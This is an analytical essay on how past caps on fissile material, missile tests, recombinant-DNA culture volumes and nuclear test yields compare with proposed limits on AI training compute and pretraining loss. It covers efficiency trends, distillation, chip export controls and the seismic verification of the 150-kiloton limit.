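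Some of the new capacity went into fuel for power stations, naval reactors and foreign customers. After subtracting those uses, Podvig estimates that about two-thirds of Soviet enrichment work through 1987 was available for weapons. The Soviet Union stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1988, after making about 1,250 tons of weapon-grade material. The United States had made about 850 tons of highly enriched uranium for all purposes. These totals rule out a lasting Soviet halt like the American one, though not a temporary cut after 1964.

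The two governments never agreed on how to check each other's cuts. American officials were willing to let an inspector stand in the doorway of a closed reactor to see whether anyone was working inside. The Soviet reply did not address the offer, and the ambassador explained that his government's traditional policy was no inspection without actual disarmament, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Inspection would have changed little about the American closures, which the United States already wanted to make, and there was no agreed figure for Soviet uranium that an inspector could have checked.

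### North Korea's halts to missile flights

In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket, the Taepodong-1, over Japan but failed to put a satellite into orbit. In September 1999 North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles and the United States agreed to ease some sanctions, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones*. The halt was part of a loose bargain, so it was not purely unilateral. North Korea tied it to continuing talks with Washington, and a week after making the pledge it declared that it had a right to launch missiles.

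The limit applied only to flights, so engineers could still develop missiles on the ground. In mid-2001 North Korea tested an engine for its long-range missile. The Washington Times (2001) reported that American intelligence officials considered this the first major development in the programme since the 1998 launch. North Korea also continued to fire short-range rockets into the Sea of Japan, according to VOA. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons technology, reported in 2000 that the country was still developing long-range missiles and exporting missile parts. Foreign customers who flew similar missiles could in principle have shared their results with North Korea, which would have moved some of the testing abroad.

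North Korea renewed the promise several times. It extended the halt in June 2000, according to the Wisconsin Project. In October 2000 its leader, Kim Jong Il, told the American secretary of state that the country would not test the Taepodong-1 again, and in September 2002 North Korea told Japan that it intended to continue the halt beyond 2003, the Arms Control Association reported. North Korea later declared that the halt was no longer valid because the Bush administration had suspended missile talks in 2001, but it did not immediately resume flights, according to a later report by the association. The halt on long-range launches lasted until July 2006 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006).

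The halt may have delayed the first flight of a larger North Korean missile, the Taepodong-2, by up to seven years. In July 1999, two months before the pledge, officials said North Korea was planning to test it. It did not fly until July 2006, when it failed after 42 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2006). An earlier launch might have failed too, but engineers would have had those years to find the fault and try again.

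That makes the first halt a fairly strong case of restraint. Engine tests on the ground cannot show whether a whole missile will survive the stresses of flight or whether its stages will separate properly. North Korea had only one long-range flight to learn from, and it had not fully succeeded. Technical problems and a lack of money may also explain part of the delay.

North Korea began its second halt from a much stronger position, having flown intercontinental missiles three times in 2017. In April 2018, shortly before summits with the South Korean and American presidents, its leader, Kim Jong Un, announced that the country would stop testing both these missiles and nuclear weapons, and said that it no longer needed such tests.

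North Korea also continued its shorter-range work during the second halt. From May 2019 it tested new short-range solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch faster than missiles they must first fill with liquid fuel. It tested engines on the ground in December 2019 and displayed a larger intercontinental missile at a parade in October 2020. It resumed flight tests of intercontinental missiles in early 2022 and flew its first solid-fuel one in April 2023.

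The second halt probably delayed improvements to North Korea's largest missiles, since more than four years passed between intercontinental flights. But North Korea had already flown a basic intercontinental missile, so the halt did not prevent it from obtaining one. Work on smaller solid-fuel missiles also gave its engineers experience they could use in larger ones.

### Iran's limit on missile range

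In October 2017 Mohammad Ali Jafari, then commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had limited the country's ballistic missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres. Jafari said that Iran could build longer-range missiles, but that 2,000 kilometres was enough for the time being because it covered American forces in the region. Israel, about 1,000 kilometres from western Iran, was also within that range, but most of Europe was not.

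A missile's range also depends on the weight of its warhead. The Khorramshahr, which Iran displayed in 2017, can carry an unusually heavy warhead of around 1,500 kilograms or more over the declared 2,000 kilometres, and it would fly farther with a lighter one. A government could therefore keep to the limit in every test and still own a missile able to exceed it.

Iranian engineers could still do two kinds of work under the limit. The first was improving accuracy, which matters more than extra range against nearby targets. In January 2020 Iranian missiles hit individual buildings at the Ayn al-Asad base in Iraq, where American troops were stationed. But Iran had been working on accuracy before Jafari described the limit, and it had good military reasons to continue anyway, so this progress is weak evidence that the limit diverted effort from range to accuracy.

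The second was space launchers. Iran put its first satellite into orbit in 2009, and the Revolutionary Guards launched one of their own in April 2020. Satellite launchers and long-range missiles both use large engines, stage separation and guidance. But a satellite launcher does not have to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere, and warheads re-enter faster and get hotter as range increases. The space programme could therefore replace only part of the flight testing a longer-range missile would need.

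The limit probably slowed the open development of such a missile. But Iran's commanders had said they did not need one, so it is hard to know how much sooner Iran would have built it without the limit.

### The ten-litre limit on altered cultures

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments it considered most dangerous. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

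The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. They applied to research the agency funded, and a committee at each institution oversaw the work. The barred experiments included cultures of more than about 10 litres containing recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, because larger volumes were more likely to escape. A 1978 revision extended the limit to other recombinant organisms unless researchers had carefully analysed the inserted DNA and shown that it was harmless. An NIH advisory committee could approve exceptions.

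In 1978 scientists working with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, used bacteria to make human insulin in the laboratory. Ten litres of culture is enough to test whether bacteria can make a human protein, but Genentech and its partner, the drug company Eli Lilly, needed much larger cultures for commercial production. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but many followed them, partly because Congress was considering laws that might have been stricter.

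The companies asked the NIH for permission to exceed the limit, and by 1980 the agency had begun to grant it. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982. During those years Lilly also had to develop a manufacturing process and test the drug in patients, so the limit probably delayed it little. The NIH later left decisions on larger cultures to the institutions' own committees. The 10-litre figure remained as a threshold for review, much like the compute thresholds in AI law.

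A better-known case of displacement involved a different part of the guidelines. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human insulin gene, which required the strictest level of containment. In September 1978 the team travelled to a suitable laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England. After several weeks, they found that rat DNA had contaminated their material and that they had copied the rat gene instead.

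Genentech's collaborators had avoided the same requirement by assembling the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated as less risky than natural human DNA. They announced their success in the same month. The containment rule therefore pushed work to another country and to another method, and the new method was more successful. The 10-litre limit affected neither move, because both teams worked with small volumes.

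### When the limited quantity was a bottleneck

A capped quantity is a bottleneck when a party needs more of it for its next step and has no good substitute. By this test, the limits differ mainly in how far the work had advanced when they began.

| Limit | Need for more of the capped quantity | What probably slowed | What continued or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fissile production, 1964 | Low, because of large stocks | Very little beyond what planners already wanted | Weapons tests, new warheads and naval fuel |
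| Soviet plutonium reactors, 1964 | Unclear | Growth in production, by up to about a ton a year | Production at existing reactors and uranium enrichment |
| North Korean long-range flights, 1999–2006 | High, after one partly failed flight | First flight of the Taepodong-2, by up to seven years | Engine tests and short-range firings |
| North Korean intercontinental flights, 2018–2022 | Lower, after three flights in 2017 | Improvements to intercontinental missiles | Solid-fuel and short-range missiles |
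| Iranian missile range | Low for nearby targets | Open testing of longer-range missiles | Accuracy and space launchers |
| American laboratory cultures, from 1976 | Low for research, high for manufacturing | Commercial production, probably only slightly | Small-scale research |

The two North Korean halts are the most useful comparison because the same country stopped much the same kind of test both times. In 1999 it still had to learn how to fly a long-range missile. By 2018 it had, so four years without intercontinental flights set it back less. A cap can therefore become much less restrictive even if no one raises or breaks it.

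The 10-litre limit, by contrast, hardly affected early research but would have constrained companies once they tried to manufacture a product. By then, the companies had a valuable medicine to offer and the NIH had more reason to think the cultures were safe, so it granted exceptions. If a cap restrains no one until the technology becomes useful, the pressure to relax it is likely to be greatest just as it starts to bind.

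Governments also tend to accept limits where they expect to lose least. American planners had too much fissile material, Kim Jong Un said he had finished testing, and Iranian commanders could already reach their main targets. The small effect of these caps is therefore a poor guide to what a tighter one would do. If President Truman had stopped American production in the early 1950s, when the arsenal was still small, he would have prevented the United States from building thousands of weapons, but it would have been much harder to persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to agree.

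## What a limit on AI training compute would block

Training compute is a bottleneck for AI if better models need ever larger training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But OpenAI's pretraining improved steeply again in 2026. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. A cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would not have stopped GPT-5, but it might have stopped some of the stronger models that came a year later.

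### What it took to discover past innovations

Better methods are the main substitute for compute, so a cap's effect depends partly on how much compute researchers need to discover them. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which is the source of the eight-chip figure that Scher cites.

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors, including new model designs, better ways of preparing data, and ways of spreading one training run over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the combined speed of the researchers' chips and the total operations they used. The estimate of total operations came mainly from adding up the compute of every model the researchers had trained for the paper.

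Barnett then asked which of these innovations researchers could still have developed under two kinds of cap. An operations cap limits how much computing a developer does in a given period, such as a month. Barnett considered a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which was about 10^21 operations, judging by Transformer's comparison with a run a million times larger. A hardware cap limits the chips a developer may own and use. Barnett considered a cap of eight H100 chips, which together perform about 8,000 trillion operations per second. Five of the innovations show how the two caps differ.

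| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware (trillion operations per second) | Within GPT-2's compute? | Within eight H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| RMSNorm, which keeps a model's internal signals at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | Yes | Yes |
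| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's calculations | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 | Yes | Yes |
| ZeRO, which splits a model's parameters and the running calculations that update them among many chips, so that no chip has to store them all | Negligible | 50,000 | Yes | No |

ZeRO needed very little total computing because its inventors could check it without training whole models, but they tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

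Either cap would have allowed about half of the innovations. Both are extremely tight by the standards of AI law, since GPT-2's compute is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Over time, the hardware cap allows more compute than the other, because eight H100s running at a third of their rated speed could repeat GPT-2's training about seven times in a month.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. The innovations used such widely varying amounts of compute that doubling or halving a cap only slightly changes how many it would allow. Researchers working under a cap could also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the true share allowed might be higher than half.

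It might also be lower, because published papers seldom report failed experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said this is true of many innovations. Barnett's estimates cover the first paper on each idea and often leave out later tests at scale. They also leave out secret methods developed by companies such as OpenAI, and those methods may take more compute to develop.

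Innovations that used a substantial amount of computing have also used more of it over time, with operations growing about 2.5-fold a year and hardware about twofold. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation in this group would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap at those levels might slow research. But researchers with plenty of chips may use more of them than they need, so the trend doesn't show that small-scale discoveries are running out.

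### Experiments outside the final run

Barnett's caps would restrict research as a whole, whereas the AI limits proposed so far mostly concern the training runs that produce new models. Those runs account for a small part of research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of that on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

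A ceiling on the size of one run would not affect most of that work. It would also shift little computing to research. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and spent the money on experiments, its experiment budget would have grown by about 11%. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, that increase would have sped up its research by about 5%. A capped developer would therefore need help from AI researchers, or much more money, to double the pace at which its methods improve.

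These are shares of spending. The final run's share of operations was probably larger, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, a developer with a frozen training run could continue most of its research at almost the same pace.

### How fast training is becoming more efficient

Estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from less than twofold to about 60-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed them in February 2026 and guessed that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. Ho gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, and warned that the guess might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a four- or fivefold yearly improvement when it uses Meta's early Llama models to measure how much extra compute improves a model's ability, with error margins from no improvement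 to tenfold.

The highest and lowest estimates measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of ability, usually after another company has shown that the level is possible. The later developer may have copied the first company's methods or trained on its model's answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the low estimate, an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. That estimate leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress.

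For a cap on the leading developer, the relevant estimate of efficiency gains excludes those from catching up, because the leader has nobody ahead of it to copy. In the effective-compute calculation, where training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a capped developer keeps about a quarter of its former rate of progress if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, and about 62% if it improves tenfold. Whether the cap slows the leader greatly or moderately therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is right.

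Some of the measured gains from better algorithms might also disappear under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that in models trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over ten years, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. At the scale of the largest models, the gain was in the thousands, mostly because the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that efficiency would have appeared to improve much less if developers had not also been adding compute.

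A cap adopted now would start from a much higher level of compute than those small experiments used, and a developer would lose only the gains from further growth. The loss would have been much greater in 2019. Ho points out that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Like a limit on North Korea's missile flights, a compute cap blocks less once the party it restricts has passed the difficult stage.

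### Learning and computing after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is one way to improve a model without a larger pretraining run. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. OpenAI used it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models were as large an improvement on some benchmarks as the transformer was. Ho's review includes an estimate that the early gain on difficult science and mathematics questions was roughly equivalent to using ten times more training compute.

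Whether a cap restricts reinforcement learning depends on what it counts. A limit on pretraining wouldn't cover it, but a limit on all training operations would, and would restrain developers more as they used more compute for reinforcement learning. Even then, reinforcement learning would count for less than pretraining that occupied the same chips for the same time. Denain and Wu assume that it uses a smaller share of a chip's rated speed, because the model spends much of the time writing out attempts.

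Developers can also let a finished model do more computing for each answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models this process mathematically and reproduces the experimental finding that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used. If ten times as much computing adds five percentage points, for instance, a hundred times as much adds ten. Extra computing can also extend what a model can do, since on some tasks reasoning step by step succeeds where making the model larger has stopped helping.

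The same trade-off between computation in training and computation in use appeared in game-playing programs long before language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied little on machine learning and examined more than 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, a harder game for computers, while examining far fewer positions, because training had taught it which moves were worth examining. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as much stronger with search than without.

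Extra compute for running a model helps little if the model's individual attempts are poor. Pachocki says GPT-4 was good enough at step-by-step reasoning to make reasoning models worth building. A cap on pretraining just below GPT-4's compute might therefore have prevented much of the later progress, while a cap just above it would still have allowed developers to build reasoning models. Existing law does not cover the compute used to run models. Ansari notes that the European threshold, an American one that has since been revoked, and Britain's code of practice all count only training compute.

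### Learning from a stronger model

A developer under a cap can reach a known level of ability with less compute by distilling a stronger model. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a cap on individual training runs would not count that compute toward DistilBERT's total either.

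Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that, for today's models, distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. The savings shrink if the student model is too small. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model of similar active size, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Developers still seem to need large-scale reinforcement learning to teach broad reasoning.

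Distillation also requires an existing stronger model. A company that caps itself while others continue can distill their models and fall less far behind. If every developer kept the same cap, distillation could make existing abilities cheaper and spread them to more companies, but it would not by itself produce a model better than the best one already trained. A general cap could therefore slow the most advanced work while dangerous abilities still spread to people with few chips.

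### Chip controls on China

The American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers is the closest thing to a natural experiment in developing AI with less compute. The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022. It imposed this limit on a rival and intended it to do harm, so the experiment avoids one problem with the missile and fissile-material cases, in which governments mostly chose limits that required them to sacrifice little.

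Chip controls restrict more than a training cap would, because a shortage of chips also limits experiments and the running of trained models. Their effect should therefore be larger. But Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, obtained smuggled ones, and learned from American models whose developers faced no such limit. This makes the effect look smaller than it would be if everyone had kept to the same limit.

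Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, though it was cheaper to run than a small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI (2026) later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

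The lag has stayed short even though Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, and both see compute grow fourfold and efficiency tenfold a year. The follower then reaches each level this long after the leader:

log 10 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months

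The calculation matches the observed lag partly by luck, because its inputs are rough. But it shows why a large compute shortage can produce a modest delay, as long as the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower's compute stopped growing and the leader's did not, the lag would lengthen by about four and a half months every year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries has barely changed, and that this is why the gap in ability has barely changed either. So far, the controls have mostly kept the follower behind in compute rather than stopped its compute from growing.

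Commentators who doubt that compute matters so much often point to Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by Moonshot, a Beijing company with about 300 employees. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was strong but no longer the best model. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had said Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Its founder later said Moonshot's research had made up for much of the shortage. One DeepMind researcher thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cited analysts who said the model highlighted the limits of American chip controls.

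K3 is also very large, however, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought its size explained many of its gains. He put it at least four months behind the leaders, probably six, and exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It also uses many tokens to answer, so it is not especially cheap to run. Although K3 is good evidence that a skilled company can do a lot with limited compute, it is only weak evidence that such a company doesn't need large training runs.

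Moonshot seems to think it needs overseas computing. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that give Chinese companies more computing than about 750 H100s provide. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cited a person with knowledge of the company's operations. The person said that computing available in China could not make up for the loss and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

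That is a worst-case forecast from a company that is unusually dependent on foreign data centres. It also concerns the time between releases, and a model released after a year may be a bigger advance than one released after six months. But Moonshot has strong researchers and good reason to use less compute, and it still expects a long delay, which suggests that better methods cannot fully replace compute.

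China as a whole has more alternatives to rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule blocks delays China's supply of compute for training those models by a little over a month, as measured at the end of 2028. Blocking half would delay it by five to six months. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in what the models can do, because Chinese developers can still learn from American ones.

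American companies were also making distillation harder, which complicates the experiment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that limits on distillation would first affect the later stages of training, whereas less overseas compute would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, was late partly because of the obstacles to distillation, and the chip rule could delay it further. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models about three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, better methods will have replaced at least part of the missing compute.

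Chinese companies may also replace some of the chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on processors from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that succeeds, it would weaken the chip controls, but it would not show how to get around a training cap, because a cap on operations applies whichever company made the chips.

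### A ceiling on log-perplexity

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal would limit what pretraining achieves, regardless of how much compute it uses. His measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which falls as a model predicts better. OpenAI's models went from a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. The company began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

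OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He named neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to Rosario (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

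A common formula for the pretraining loss, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out, shows how this differs from a compute cap:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never completely predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a compute cap limits the product of N and D. A developer with a better algorithm or better data can still lower the loss, in effect by making A or B smaller. A limit on log-perplexity sets a minimum for L itself, so it restricts better methods as much as bigger runs, even if AI systems discover those methods. Pachocki's main worry for 2027 is that they will.

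The measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models' abilities grew, because it covers only how well the underlying model predicts the next token after pretraining. It therefore leaves out two later improvements: reinforcement learning taught the newer models to use their knowledge better, and they used more compute on each answer.

A ceiling might have done more in 2026. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. If OpenAI had kept to a ceiling of 0.80, it could not have trained the model that scored 0.76 and produced the mathematics results. But it might have got some of the same results later from a weaker model with better post-training. Mowshowitz doubts that the two events prove a causal link, since almost everything about the models was improving at once.

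Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the graph's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the score. It also tested the models on a fairly small amount of code. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Choosing the number would be difficult too, because nobody knows the value of E. If E is 0.50, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the removable error. If it is 0.65, the same drop removed 58%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. A limit only slightly below the current best score could therefore allow a large advance.

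Holding the best score steady would not stop the compute needed to reach it from falling. If efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, a developer could reach the same score after two years with about a hundredth of the compute. Many more companies could then build models at the limit, and the leading developers could save better methods for when the limit rose. Developers could avoid some of this by also restricting research, or by lowering the compute allowed at each score, but Pachocki's essay proposes neither.

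The proposal would also need scores that can be compared across companies. Microsoft reported a comparable score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that other developers might have to report bits per byte instead, which measures prediction error against the length of the original text. They would also need a new set of test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* included a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

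## Whether outsiders can tell that a cap is kept

The 150-kiloton limit went unratified for 14 years, and for most of that time no foreign inspector visited a Soviet or American test site. Seismometers abroad could still detect explosions far below the limit. In July 1985 an array in Norway recorded a Soviet test of about a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away.

An observer has to detect a seismic signal and then decide whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. Location and depth are enough to rule out most earthquakes, and the mix of waves helps identify the rest. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake produces more shear waves because two blocks of rock slip past each other.

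Those two steps are enough to check a ban, unless an explosion is so small that its signal is faint or ambiguous. Checking a yield limit also requires measuring the explosion's size, which caused nearly all the trouble over the 150-kiloton limit.

### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists usually start with the P wave, the compressional wave that arrives first. For each station they calculate a magnitude:

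magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + C

A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds, in nanometres. T is the time in seconds that one swing takes, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield, using a formula based on tests whose yields they know. Van der Vink and Paine give its general form:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

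The bias correction allows for differences in geology between test sites. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the P wave, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The US government kept its own values of a and b secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published formulas for both sites, with the yield in kilotons:

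Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

By these formulas, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who has only the Nevada formula must subtract a correction from the magnitude of a Soviet test before estimating its yield, and the estimate depends heavily on the size of that correction.

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield of a true 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan |
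|---|---|
| None | About 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | About 265 kilotons |
| 0.4 | About 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | About 130 kilotons |

American seismologists knew about the problem from one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded a device called LONGSHOT on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada-based formula put it at 300 kilotons, or 3.75 times too high. With the slope of the published Nevada formula, the bias comes to:

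0.81 × log(300 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.46

LONGSHOT's signal was nearly half a magnitude unit stronger than that of a Nevada explosion of the same size. Analysts could calculate this because they knew LONGSHOT's true yield. They had no Soviet explosion of known yield because the 1974 protocol called for the two countries to exchange such data only after ratification.

Some random error remains even with the right correction. In 1974 American officials considered their estimates accurate to within a factor of two. If so, 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half would fall between 118 and 190. Combining independent methods narrows the range. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

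F = K^(1 ÷ √Z)

Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. One of the other methods uses Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. They lose little strength to the hot rock below Nevada, so they don't need the bias correction that P waves need. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) compared P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet tests. The uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves.

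A government that broke a 150-kiloton cap could not rely on random error to hide it. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower. A 200-kiloton test would appear to comply about one time in five. But averaging six tests reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3, just enough to distinguish a series at 200 kilotons from one at 150. Averaging does not help if the bias correction is wrong, because the same error affects every estimate.

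### Did the Soviet Union keep to 150 kilotons?

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government used 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for the Kazakhstan site. With a correction of 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 265 kilotons, as the table above shows. From 1981 until 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

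In 1984 the Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union was cheating, using a comparison that seemed to avoid the bias problem. Tests at the same site share the same geology, so analysts can compare them without knowing the right correction. On this comparison, Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were close to the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were close to 300 kilotons. If the later ones were legal, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which Heritage found hard to believe. Heritage also argued that new Soviet missiles carried warheads in the megaton range, giving designers a strong reason to test above the limit.

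The seismologists' figures show the same increase but give lower yields for both periods. Evernden and Marsh report that the magnitudes of the larger Soviet tests rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. Their Nevada formula, with a correction of 0.45, converts those magnitudes to yields of about 55 and 170 kilotons. If these yields are right, the Soviet Union started far below the limit, which Heritage thought incredible. This would be odd, but designers who cannot predict a yield precisely, and who know that a suspicious rival is watching, have some reason to start low.

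Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the five largest tests since 1978 ranged from 155 to 195 kilotons. The Soviet Union might have slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in those tests, or the correction might still have been a little too small. Van der Vink and Paine report that, at a 90% confidence level, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from yields of 150 kilotons or less. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. The treaty also allowed for slight, accidental breaches, under what was nicknamed the "whoops" clause, which made a violation even harder to prove.

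Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, which gave them a reason to defend the Soviet record. But the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no such reason, had interpreted the seismic data much as Evernden and Marsh did. US officials sometimes treated the uncertainty itself as grounds for alleging violations. In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

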